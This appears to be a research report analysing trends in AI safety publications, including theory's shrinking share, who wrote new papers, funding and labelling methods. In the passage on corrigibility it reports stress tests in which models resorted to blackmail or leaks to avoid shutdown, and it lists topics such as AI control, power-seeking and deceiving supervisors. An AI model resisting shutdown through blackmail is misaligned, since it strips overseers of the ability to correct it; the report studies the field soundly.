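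Some theory papers may be classified under other topics, but probably not a large number of purely theoretical ones. A proof about how people could supervise a more capable AI, for example, might count as scalable oversight. Of the safety papers Silva and Oduro analyzed, 93.8% rely on automated metrics. Only about 135 don't, and these include studies of human participants. The number of theory papers could still be higher than 135, because some contain a small experiment and may be counted among the papers that use automated metrics.

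Philosophy is more common under ethics, where Silva and Oduro count 313 papers on "normative and philosophical foundations", more than eight times the 37 on agent foundations. So the conferences do publish conceptual arguments about AI, but this definition of safety excludes most of them.

### Where the rest of the theory is

The 2025 Shallow Review lists far more theory than the conferences published that year. The *Theory* section of its website covers nine research agendas with a total of 65 outputs, or 8.4% of the 772 outputs across all agendas.

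| Agenda | What researchers are trying to do | Outputs | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Give precise meanings to ideas such as agency and optimisation | 10 | no estimate |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Prove what very capable systems would tend to do, such as seek power | 10 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Find out how minds form concepts, and when one mind's concepts translate into another's | 10 | 1–10 |
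| Other corrigibility work | Identify what stops AI systems from accepting correction | 9 | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | Infer an AI's goals without relying on details of its hardware or network | 7 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of what makes two of them aligned | 6 | 3 |
| Heuristic explanations | Use formal explanations of a network to predict rare, extreme behaviour | 5 | 1–10 |
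| Tiling agents | Prevent an aligned agent from modifying itself into an unaligned one | 4 | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method works given enough data, training time and network capacity | 4 | 5–10 |

In 2025 the ten conferences had about 417 papers on interpretability and understanding, about twice the 202 outputs in the review's white-box section. Theory had only 8 conference papers but 65 outputs in the review. Even if all 8 papers are among those 65 outputs, the other 57 either appeared outside these conferences or were classified under another topic.

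The review lists 10 outputs under agent foundations alone, or 1.3%, close to the Tracker's 1.2%. But Silva and Oduro have no other category for theory, so they would have to count a paper on natural abstractions as agent foundations or put it in a less theoretical category, such as interpretability. Their study is therefore better compared with all nine theory agendas in the review, which total 8.4%. That total may overstate theory's share of the effort, because the review counts short forum posts the same as full papers.

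*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* may also understate the amount of theoretical work. It is organised around agendas, and notes that this leaves out exploratory research, meaning "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". Such a list could easily miss theorists who are still working out what their problem is.

### Why databases miss it

ETO's definition of safety excludes research agendas and most other theory. In one of its examples, an article arguing that utilitarian ethics is better in theory than duty-based ethics, and that AI developers should therefore favour it, probably wouldn't count as safety research. An article on how to make AI systems stick to utilitarian values probably would, because it is more directly relevant to a system in use.

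ETO's criteria could include or exclude *Corrigibility*, the 2015 paper on agents that don't resist being switched off. The paper is about monitoring and controlling AI systems, which ETO includes. But its main contribution is arguably to define a problem and show that some natural solutions fail, and ETO's rules of thumb count against that kind of paper.

The *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on AI risk, includes the same work. Its first example of safety research is outlining a set of technical problems and arguing that solving them would reduce existential risk from AI. Arguing that an existing set of problems is misguided also counts. A research agenda is therefore a central example of safety research under this definition, although the other definition excludes it. But the institute's definition is much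 narrower in another respect, since it covers only catastrophes that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential.

Keyword searches can miss early theoretical work because the phrase "agent foundations" came into use after the work had begun. MIRI turned to formal mathematics in 2013, working on subjects such as decision theory, but the arXiv genealogy's search for the topic finds very little before 2024. Taken literally, its results would suggest that theoretical work began around the time MIRI was leaving it.

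Forum posts are the biggest gap in the evidence, because most of the theory was on the Alignment Forum. Theory made up 46% of the articles that Kirchner and colleagues collected from the forum, but their collection ends in 2022. The Conference Tracker's team mentions forum posts only as possible future work. For the 2024 Shallow Review, Arb Research collected every Alignment Forum post but reviewed only the top 100, ranked by readers' votes and novelty. These sources can't show whether theory on the forum grew, held steady or shrank after 2022.

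### Theory in three Shallow Reviews

The three editions of the Shallow Review give some idea of what happened to individual agendas. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), divided theory into complete "end-to-end" solutions, agency, corrigibility, ontology (how an AI divides up the world) and cooperation. The 2024 edition kept much the same arrangement and gave staff estimates for 14 entries. The 2025 edition listed only nine theory entries, but much of the drop comes from rearranging the list.

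Three of the 14 entries were about cooperation, including how AI systems should behave towards each other when their interests conflict. The 2025 edition moved this subject to a new section called "Multi-agent first", which has 62 outputs. One of the section's agendas, with 12 outputs, is explicitly theoretical. Counting those 12 outputs as theory would raise theory's share of the 2025 review from 8.4% to 10%.

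Four of the other 11 entries carried over under the same or a similar name: the learning-theoretic agenda, behaviour alignment theory, natural abstractions and heuristic explanations. A fifth, for a small group called Dovetail, was merged into the broader entry for agent foundations, which lists all five of Dovetail's researchers. The remaining four entries in 2025 are new.

Six agendas from 2024 have no theory entry of their own in 2025:

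- question-answer counterfactual intervals, a scheme for having an AI work out its own objective
- causal incentives, which used models of cause and effect to understand agents
- hierarchical agency, about agents made up of smaller agents
- shard theory, which treats an agent's behaviour as the product of many competing influences
- boundaries, an attempt to formalise the separation between an agent and its surroundings
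- understanding optimisation, which looked for a formal measure of "optimisation power"

This doesn't mean work on all six stopped. The 2024 edition already described shard theory as more of an empirical machine learning agenda. Two of its researchers, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, appear in the 2025 edition under "inoculation prompting", a training method that asks a model for mild misbehaviour so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. In a count by topic, their work would have moved from theory to alignment training.

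Staff estimates don't show a clear change either. Without the cooperation entries, the 2024 figures add up to between 14 and 86 full-time researchers. The 2025 figures add up to between 14 and 73, but they leave out agent foundations, which has no estimate. With ranges this wide, the number of researchers could have halved or doubled. The ranges do show that theory is small, since the 2025 edition estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering neural networks alone. The learning-theoretic agenda had three people in both years, too few to raise their output 38-fold.

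Theory also received little funding. The 2024 edition lists publicly announced funding for 2023–2024, and its theory agendas, again excluding cooperation, total about $2.5 million. The Alignment Research Center's theory team received $1.7 million of that for its work on heuristic explanations. FAR, which works mostly on robustness and interpretability, had $10.3 million. Several theory agendas have no public figure, so their real total was higher.

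### Institutes that closed or changed course

In the arXiv genealogy's table of events, the share classed as "foundations and strategy" also fell, from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The category includes agent foundations, value learning (how a machine could learn what people value), forecasting, and "macrostrategy" (broad reasoning about humanity's long-term future).

The number of events in this category stayed nearly level while their share fell from 67% to 6%. The table has only nine events for 2005–2013, and six of them are in this category. It has 82 for 2024 to mid-2026, not counting grants and other funding, and 6% of those is about five. Because the later period is much shorter, events in this category became more frequent.

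The events also don't measure research output. Every event up to 2012 is the founding of an organisation. The few recent events include MIRI's move away from technical research, so the table records departures as well as new work. Its coverage is also uneven. The 67% figure is therefore best read as showing that philosophers and theorists founded the field, not how much theory they produced.

The departures are better evidence of decline. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom opened at Oxford in 2005, closed in April 2024. MIRI shifted to communications and policy that year and continued alignment research on a much smaller scale. The 2024 Shallow Review lists MIRI's agent foundations team among the inactive groups, but adds that some former members of these groups still work on alignment elsewhere.

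These losses can't explain most of the fall in theory's share at conferences. The share had already dropped to an average of 2.7% in 2021–2024, and most papers at the 2024 conferences must have been written before MIRI changed course or shortly after. MIRI had also stopped publishing most of its research well before then, so paper counts already left out much of its work and would barely change when that work ended. The real decline in theoretical research could therefore be larger than any of these datasets shows.

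The genealogy suggests, as an interpretation, that abstract theory stopped convincing donors once large language models became the centre of attention. Its own figures don't fit this very well, because agent foundations received more grant money per arXiv paper than the average topic. That could mean donors were generous, or that much of the theory they funded never appeared on arXiv under that name.

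Some newer money has come from governments. The UK AI Security Institute funds the agenda on asymptotic guarantees, one of the new entries in 2025, and several of its own staff work on it. The 2025 edition also lists the institute, which was not listed in 2024, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as backers of the learning-theoretic agenda.

Britain's research agency ARIA has a much larger programme, Safeguarded AI, with a budget of about $74 million. It funds work on AI systems whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee of meeting a formal safety specification. This work is mathematical, but Arb Research lists it under "safety by construction" rather than theory. The genealogy's figures also imply about $34 million for the UK institute's Alignment Project, but they don't separate out the share that goes to theory.

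One kind of theoretical work shows signs of renewal. Governments have mainly funded research on proofs and guarantees that engineers might one day apply to a working system. There is less evidence of new support for philosophical questions such as what an agent is.

### Does the smaller share matter?

The first argument for calling the shift a loss is that few people work on some problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts the agendas that address each of 13 problems from a list by the researcher known as davidad.

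| Problem | Agendas in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool the people supervising it | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| Systems with very different goals may all seek power and self-preservation | 8 |
| An agent with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| People may be unable to negotiate meaningfully with a superintelligence | 3 |

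Researchers can study versions of the first three problems on today's models. The last three depend more on how a much more capable agent would reason and are closer to what MIRI's theorists worked on. If future systems differ from current ones in important ways, a field that mostly runs experiments could miss the difference until it is too late to develop the theory.

Arb Research labels six of the nine theory agendas as aimed at the "worst case", in which AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive people from the start. Only one of the 25 black-box agendas, AI control, has that label. Theory would therefore matter most if alignment turns out to be very hard. The labels are rough guesses, though, and Alex Altair of Dovetail objected that his group's work belonged under "pessimistic" instead.

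The agenda counts in *Orthodox Problems* don't measure effort, because an agenda can be one person or several hundred. The two theory entries on corrigibility, for example, have 19 outputs between them, a fair amount for a problem that only six agendas address. The full list also includes the problem that the plans needed to prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to check. No agendas address it, but the 2024 edition describes it as largely outside the review's scope, so the zero isn't good evidence of neglect.

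There is also a reasonable case that the fall in theory's share is healthy. Every new model has to be tested and every new defence invites new attacks, so empirical work grows with the industry. A proof only has to be found once, so theory's share would probably fall in any safety field that grew alongside a large industry, even one with as many theorists as it could use. This means that 17.6% was never a sensible target, though it doesn't show that eight conference papers a year is enough.

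Some questions have also moved from theory to experiment. In 2015 no AI system could understand that its operators planned to switch it off, so *Corrigibility* analyzed hypothetical agents. In June 2025, Anthropic reported stress tests in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid shutdown. A count by topic would put that study under evaluations or model organisms, although it concerns the same problem as *Corrigibility*.

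The experiments don't replace the theory, however. They can show that a model resists shutdown and how often, but more of them wouldn't supply the goal that *Corrigibility* looked for and didn't find.

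## Did newcomers cause the shift?

Researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations wrote most of the new papers, but nobody has shown that their arrival changed the mix of topics. Most available figures cover either authors or topics, not both. The few organisations with records spanning several years also changed what they researched, so newcomers are probably only part of the explanation.

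### Who wrote the new papers

In the Conference Tracker, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 (56%) had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026 (16%). Papers with a link increased 30-fold, while papers without one increased 201-fold, from 4 to 804. Of the 945 additional papers, 800 had no such link.

The Tracker's team finds these links by searching each paper's front page and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classifies each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and identifies which organisation led the work. A company counts as the lead only if its own authors led the paper, so one Google DeepMind co-author among university researchers isn't enough. A fellowship programme can count as the lead based on the acknowledgements alone.

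The 150 is a lower bound, because this search misses organisations that aren't on the list and credits in an appendix. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the count to about 167, or 17.5%, so missed links explain little of the fall. The 2019 figure is much less certain because it is based on only nine papers, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 27% to 81%.

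Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers have a link. For 2020–2025, the figure is about 445 of 1,340, or a third, so the share seems to have halved to about a sixth in 2026. The drop may turn out smaller, because the 2026 data don't yet include NeurIPS and the team had only some of the full texts from ICML.

The Tracker's "outside" label also depends on ties to safety organisations, not experience. A professor who has worked on adversarial examples since 2014 without taking money from a safety funder counts as outside, while someone who writes a first safety paper on a fellowship at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, counts as inside. MATS led 48 papers, more than any other organisation on the list, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

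The number of papers per author is a more direct measure of experience. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors at 12 conferences whose papers were purely about safety, and only 1,233 of them (13%) had written more than one. Most safety authors may not stay in the field, but anyone who started in 2025 had little time to write a second paper, and the data leave out that year's ICML and NeurIPS. The share is almost the same for authors who wrote purely about ethics (14%), so the pattern isn't unique to safety.

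Staff numbers also suggest that most of the new authors work outside technical safety organisations. One set of estimates puts these organisations' full-time staff at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of safety papers in the Tracker rose from 48 to 744. To account for that increase, the organisations' output per person would have had to rise almost eightfold.

### Growth by country

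ETO's *Research Almanac* shows much faster growth in China and India than in the United States.

| Country | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Multiple | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 1.7 | 11% |
| China | 365% | 4.7 | 36% |
| India | 1,481% | 15.8 | 74% |

India's figure must partly reflect a low starting point. The American figure shows how broad ETO's definition is, since the Tracker's narrower count rose 41-fold over the same years. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford topped ETO's earlier ranking of organisations. Tsinghua University, in fifth place, was the only organisation in the top ten from outside the United States.

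Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, uses a definition closer to the Tracker's. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and named 11 research groups that wrote a substantial portion of them. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI later counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The monthly count thus grew nearly fourfold in a little over two years, though a single month's count can be unusually high or low.

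Most of the Chinese groups are at universities, but companies are joining too. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

We can't tell from these figures what caused the change in topics. A country's output can grow because new people take up safety or because the same people publish more. Neither ETO nor Concordia AI publishes a yearly breakdown of topics by country. The 2024 report mentions growing Chinese work on unlearning, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking, but there is no earlier breakdown to compare it with.

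### Separating new groups from new interests

A topic's share can rise because groups of researchers change what they work on, or because the groups that already favoured the topic grow faster than the rest. A standard calculation separates the two. For each group, let *w* be its fraction of all safety papers in a year, and let *p* be the fraction of its own papers that are on the topic. The topic's share of all safety papers, *S*, is the sum of *w* × *p* over the groups. Between year 1 and year 2 it changes by:

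*S*₂ − *S*₁ = Σ *w̄*(*p*₂ − *p*₁) + Σ *p̄*(*w*₂ − *w*₁)

A bar means the average of the two years, and Σ means the sum over all groups. The first sum is the part of the shift that comes from groups changing their topics, and the second is the part that comes from groups changing in relative size.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established groups: all safety papers | 80 | 120 |
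| Established groups: papers on the topic | 8 (10%) | 24 (20%) |
| Newer groups: all safety papers | 20 | 280 |
| Newer groups: papers on the topic | 6 (30%) | 112 (40%) |
| Topic's share of all safety papers | 14% | 34% |

The established groups' *w* falls from 80% to 30%, with an average of 55%, and the newer groups' *w* rises from 20% to 70%, with an average of 45%. In percentage points:

- changing topics: 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 10 = 10
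- changing size: 0.15 × (−50) + 0.35 × 50 = 10

Half of the topic's rise came from both older and newer groups changing their interests, even though the newer groups wrote 82% of the Year 2 papers on the topic.

A group with no papers in Year 1 has no *p*₁, so the formula doesn't work for it. One alternative is to recalculate the final share without that group. In the example, leaving out the newer groups would lower the final share from 34% to 20%, a difference of 14 points. This is more than the 10 points above because it also includes the newer groups' own change of interests.

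Neither calculation shows what caused the shift. If an established group takes up jailbreaks because a newcomer published a striking one, the formula counts this as a change in the established group's interests. If an established company hires ten new people to study interpretability, the formula also counts this as a change in the company's interests, although newcomers are doing the work.

No published analysis appears to have measured how much new and established safety researchers each contributed to the shift. Silva and Oduro report topics by year but not by type of author, while Roytburg and Miller study authors but group them only by whether they work on safety, ethics or both. The Tracker's public data would allow this analysis, because they give the year, topic and any organisational link for each paper. Looking up each author's first safety paper would identify newcomers better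 than using these links.

For the early years, though, this would detect only large changes, because the Tracker has just 114 safety papers from 2019–2022. If half of them have a link, a topic that makes up 28% of that half would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

Theory allows a rough check even without that analysis. It made up 17.6% of the 2020 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data. At that rate, the Tracker's linked organisations would have published about 26 theory papers among their 150 in 2026, almost as many as the 27 on agent foundations that the Tracker has across all years. So these organisations, too, now publish mostly on other topics. Growth outside them could still account for most of the fall in theory's share, because even if they had kept to 17.6%, their theory papers would have been only 2.8% of the 2026 total.

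### Rival explanations

At least four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different about who changed.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Newcomers choose tractable problems | New researchers do less theory than established ones, and those who try it tend to leave |
| Language models gave everyone something new to study | New and established groups change together |
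| Funders and governments paid for certain topics | Money comes before papers, and funded groups change most |
| Established groups changed direction themselves | The same organisations publish on different topics than before |

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues for the first of these. He imagines two newcomers. Alice tries to work out how to get a model to reveal what it really knows. She comes to understand why this is so hard, makes no progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other. He gets modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. As this happens to many people, the field fills with work on problems that yield results quickly.

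Wentworth adds that many newcomers notice the hard part of a problem, see no way to start and turn to something easier. He mostly blames recruitment through university clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thinks the core problems require roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc.

His argument rests on imagined people and his own experience, with no counts. He also assumes that most current work avoids the real problems. The selection effect could occur without newcomers, because Alice could have ten years' experience and still give up. He acknowledges that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on.

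Critics reply that experiments provide feedback that abstract theory lacks, and that useful work can look shallow at first, as scaling up language models once did to many academics. Some blame MIRI's pessimism for putting people off theory, which would make an established organisation the cause. Interpretability also doesn't fit the newcomer explanation neatly. The topic kept growing even though fully reverse-engineering a network has turned out to be extremely hard, but a newcomer can get a small result from a small model fairly quickly.

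The second explanation, language models, accounts well for the growth of red-teaming and preference optimisation, since both need a capable model to work on. It is less convincing for interpretability, because the arXiv genealogy's count for that topic doubled from about 34 papers in 2020 to 69 in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. Earlier language models may have contributed to that growth. This explanation is also hard to separate from the first, because language models probably attracted many of the newcomers.

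The evidence for funding as a general explanation is weaker. The Tracker found credits to Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, about 5% of those with full text available to it. No other philanthropic funder was credited in more than ten. Interpretability became the Tracker's largest topic with very little recorded grant money.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX provides a partial test of the effect of funding. Its charitable fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, and the money stopped when the company failed that November. The number of safety papers in the Tracker still doubled in 2023 and more than tripled in 2024. However, other money may have replaced it, and grants can take years to have an effect. About $326 million of the $764 million in the genealogy's itemised grants went to "field-building", such as training programmes and fellowships.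 This paid for people more than for particular topics, so it may have helped bring in the newcomers. Grant records don't include company salaries.

Some established groups did change direction, including MIRI, Google DeepMind's interpretability team and OpenAI. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would get 20% of the company's computing power over four years to work on controlling systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. As a result, research on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check) lost its main institutional backer.

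Linked organisations now account for only about a sixth of the Tracker's safety papers, but they could still change the field's totals because other researchers follow their work closely. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities. A few papers from a company could therefore influence what hundreds of outsiders study, and a count by author would attribute the change to the outsiders.

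### What the companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) assigns one category to each of 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers came from the companies' websites and from a search of arXiv for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. The table compares the results with the Tracker's closest topics.

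| Topic | Three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Conference Tracker, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (in the Tracker, alignment training and scalable oversight) | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability (at the companies, only mechanistic) | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness (in the Tracker, also red-teaming and safeguards) | 13% | 34% |
| Evaluations for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |

The categories don't match exactly, and the Tracker also includes the companies' own conference papers, but the large difference in robustness fits the idea that growth outside the companies raised the share of research on attacks and defences. A student can look for jailbreaks with little more than access to a chatbot, whereas testing a new model before release requires the developer's cooperation. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may also keep some robustness research private so that attackers don't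 learn how to get around their defences, which would add to the gap.

None of the 80 papers is about interactions between AI systems (multi-agent safety) or AI control. The Tracker has 45 papers on multi-agent safety, so other researchers evidently took it up. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to do more work on multi-agent safety, safety by design or model organisms. They based this on how each topic would affect a company's reputation, its regulatory compliance and the usefulness of its products.

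Their study covers a single period, so it can't show change. Strauss and colleagues have yearly figures, so theirs is the closest published comparison of author groups and topics. They found 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to assign each to one of eight categories. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, the universities had 438 safety papers and the companies 255. Safety made up 16% of the companies' research on generative AI and 12% of the universities'.

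The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while their attention to bias in their models declined. The list of companies stayed the same throughout, so universities and other outsiders can't have caused this by publishing more. This is fairly good evidence that established organisations changed their own topics, but it isn't conclusive, because pooling the five companies hides changes in each one's share of the research. Anthropic started only in 2021, and Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it kept more research private to protect its commercial position. If the two companies favoured different topics, the combined mix of topics would have changed even if neither company had changed its own.

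Strauss and colleagues blame the shift on commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk, which they say spread through company research and eventually reached universities. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer research that makes their products work better. It is less clear that the ideas spread from companies to universities. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the university centres they mention, opened in 2016, five years before Anthropic.

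### New organisations and their specialities

Newer organisations have different specialities from older ones, according to September 2025 estimates of staff by organisation. The table groups the active organisations by founding date and counts Apart Research once, although the original list includes it twice.

| Main speciality | Staff, organisations from before 2023 | Staff, organisations from 2023–2025 |
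|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 57 (15%) | 65 (27%) |
| Evaluations | 0 | 100 (41%) |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 11 (3%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Everything else | 303 (82%) | 77 (32%) |

New organisations therefore shifted the staff mix towards evaluations and interpretability, and added almost no one working on theory. The figures exaggerate the contrast because they count all of an organisation's staff under one speciality. All 40 of Anthropic's estimated safety staff count as interpretability researchers, and Google DeepMind's 30 count as "everything else", although both companies also test their models.

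Half of the evaluation staff work for the UK AI Security Institute, so a government decision, rather than newcomers choosing easier problems, caused much of this change. Another 31 work for METR, which is listed as dating from 2023 but was already active in 2022.

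## How much of the measured change comes from the method?

The definition of safety affects the results more than any other part of the method. Labelling errors, changes in vocabulary and AI-assisted writing also distort the counts, but none of them looks large enough to explain the several-fold rise in safety papers since 2023. These distortions matter more for small topics, where a dozen misplaced papers can reverse a trend.

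### Two definitions applied to the same papers

The best direct test uses 4,317 conference papers that two projects classified separately. Roytburg and Miller count a paper as safety if it is mainly about the technical challenge of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. Silva and Oduro count a paper as safety only if it is concerned with misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable systems, and they classify most other work on robustness and explanation as reliability. The table shows how Silva and Oduro's first screening classified papers that Roytburg and Miller had already labelled.

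| Original label | Papers | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |

The projects agree on most of the ethics papers but on only about 514 of the 1,882 safety papers. Even 514 is a high estimate, because the first screening keeps uncertain cases. If these 514 passed the second reading at the average rate of 69%, only about 19% of the 1,882 would count as safety papers.

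The 583 papers under reliability reflect a disagreement about scope. Both projects could describe a paper on an image classifier's uncertainty in the same way, but only one would call it safety research. The 604 papers under general machine learning are harder to justify as safety research. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, citing "conservative" reinforcement learning, which typically trains an agent to be cautious about actions its data barely cover.

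Most papers in Silva and Oduro's narrow safety category also fall in Roytburg and Miller's broader one. Of the about 678 shared papers that Silva and Oduro classify as safety, Roytburg and Miller classify 76% as safety and another 10% as explainability.

This has a large effect on shares. If all the papers on a topic meet both definitions, then:

share of broad safety = share of narrow safety × (narrow safety papers ÷ broad safety papers)

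For the shared papers, the last factor is about 0.36 (678 ÷ 1,882). A topic such as jailbreaks could therefore make up 20% of safety research under the narrow definition and about 7% under the broad one.

A topic can also shrink as a share of narrow safety while growing as a share of broad safety. Suppose narrow safety grows from 10% to 40% of broad safety, while a topic's share of narrow safety halves from 40% to 20%. The topic's share of broad safety then doubles from 4% to 8%. Neither project has published the overlap by year, so we can't convert one set of shares into the other.

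The overlap may well have grown. Roytburg and Miller's data stop before ICML and NeurIPS 2025, so they exclude many recent papers on language models, where the two definitions are closer. Agreement between the projects also varies by conference. It is 97% on shared papers from the ethics conference FAccT but only 37% on those from NeurIPS, so claims about safety research at machine learning conferences depend most on the definition.

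### How consistent are the labels?

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Silva and Oduro checked their labels by giving samples to a second language model, Gemma. In the first screening, each model kept about 12% of papers as safety or ethics. If both had chosen that share at random, they would have agreed about 78% of the time, because both would have rejected most papers. They agreed 98% of the time, which gives a high kappa.

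| Decision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a paper as safety or ethics, or drop it | 98% | 0.89 |
| Which group of topics it belongs to | 85% | 0.83 |
| Whether safety or ethics is a main aim | 85% | 0.46 |

The last two rows have the same agreement but very different kappas. With 14 topic groups to choose from, chance agreement is low. The question about aims is yes-or-no, and the answer is usually yes, so chance agreement is high, about 72% judging by the published figures. Those figures also imply that Gemma would have answered yes for about 90% of candidates, compared with 77% for the study's own model. Almost all the disagreements must therefore be papers that Gemma would have kept and the study dropped.

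Kappa can understate agreement when most answers are the same. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this, gives 0.79 for the question about aims. The aims label is still the least reliable in the study, and it determines whether a paper is counted.

One of the study's authors reviewed 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the study's label in 96 (73%). On the question about aims, the reviewer sided with the study's label in 29 of 34 cases. The study's model did worse on the first screening, where the reviewer preferred Gemma's answer in 18 of 30 cases. In all 18, the study had kept a paper that it should have dropped, such as one on the security of narrow models. The second reading is meant to remove such papers. A single reviewer is a fairly weak check, and this method can't find papers on which both models made the same mistake.

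Roytburg and Miller used people for more of their checking. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between two annotators who each judged 120 papers. But the annotators agreed on 111 of the 120, or 92.5%, so the reported figure seems to be the raw agreement rate rather than kappa. If both annotators accepted about half the papers, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still good.

Each project applies its own definition fairly consistently, but the projects agree on barely a quarter of the papers that one of them labels as safety research. High agreement between labellers shows that the instructions are clear, but not that they pick out the right papers.

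### Could labelling errors create a trend?

Steady errors can't create a trend on their own. Suppose a classifier finds a fraction *s* of the real safety papers and wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of all other papers. If the true share of safety papers is *p*, then:

measured share = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

As long as *s* and *f* stay constant, the measured share rises and falls with the true share, but by less. A false trend can appear only if *s* or *f* changes over time.

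A "highly capable" system meant something different in 2020, and a model from 2026 may classify a paper about GPT-2 by current standards. The wording of safety aims in recent abstracts may also be closer to that of the prompts.

This could matter a lot for Silva and Oduro's figures. The second reading removed a similar 1.5 to 2 percentage points every year, so only about a fifth to a quarter of the candidates from 2020 passed, compared with nearly four-fifths of those from 2025. They conclude that safety research became more committed to safety as it grew. They may be right, but the least reliable label removed most of the candidates from 2020, the baseline year for their growth figures.

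They don't report agreement by year, and their sample was probably too small to measure it. Excluding papers that focus on race, it has 100 safety candidates, only about five of which would be from 2020. Roytburg and Miller checked papers from ICML 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ACL 2025, so any difference between years could equally be due to the conference. A better test would have experts label the same number of papers from each year of one conference, with the dates hidden.

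Changes in labelling errors over time are very unlikely to explain the growth of the whole field. If safety's true share had stayed at its 2020 level of 0.5%, more than nine in ten of the 1,282 papers from 2025 labelled as safety research would have to be mislabelled.

Classification errors matter more for small topics. If the model wrongly put 1% of those 1,282 papers under agent foundations, it would add about 13 papers to a topic that has only eight for that year. As the field grows, a constant error rate puts more papers in the wrong topic, which could hide a real decline in a small one. This adds to the uncertainty from the tiny 2020 sample.

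### Changes in vocabulary

A keyword count is the number of papers on a topic multiplied by the fraction that use the search phrase, plus any irrelevant matches. If the number of papers triples and the fraction using the phrase rises from 20% to 60%, the count grows ninefold.

Roytburg and Miller's 114 safety keywords include some that became common with chatbots, such as "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". They also include "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any machine learning abstract. On a set of 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%.

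That is why the pair added a language model to check the keyword matches. It rejected 65% of the matches from language-processing conferences but only 2% of those from ICLR. A count based on keywords alone would therefore change with the mix of conferences, even if safety research stayed the same.

Adding synonyms to a search creates false growth when most of the added words came into use recently, even though the wider search applies to every year. The arXiv genealogy's searches gained synonyms as the project went on, so some of its topic counts may have this problem. Its compiler also dropped "truthfulness" from the field's total because that search mostly found ordinary language-processing papers on hallucination and factual accuracy.

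The term "AI safety" may be falling out of use. In 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If researchers also drop the term, a search for it could show a decline even though the same work continues.

### Old work under new labels

Authors can also change how they describe their work. For example, a group that detected unusual images in 2020 might present a similar method in 2025 as a safety monitor for language models. Part of that change is real, since the group now works on a different kind of system. But a classifier given only the title and abstract can't measure how much of the method is new.

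If papers with a new label cite the same earlier work as papers with an old one, relabelling is a likely explanation for the new label's growth. Toner and Acharya's citation clusters would suit this test because they can group papers that share no keywords. Researchers could also compare the same authors' methods before and after they start using safety vocabulary. Neither conference project has made these comparisons, so we don't know how much of the growth is relabelling.

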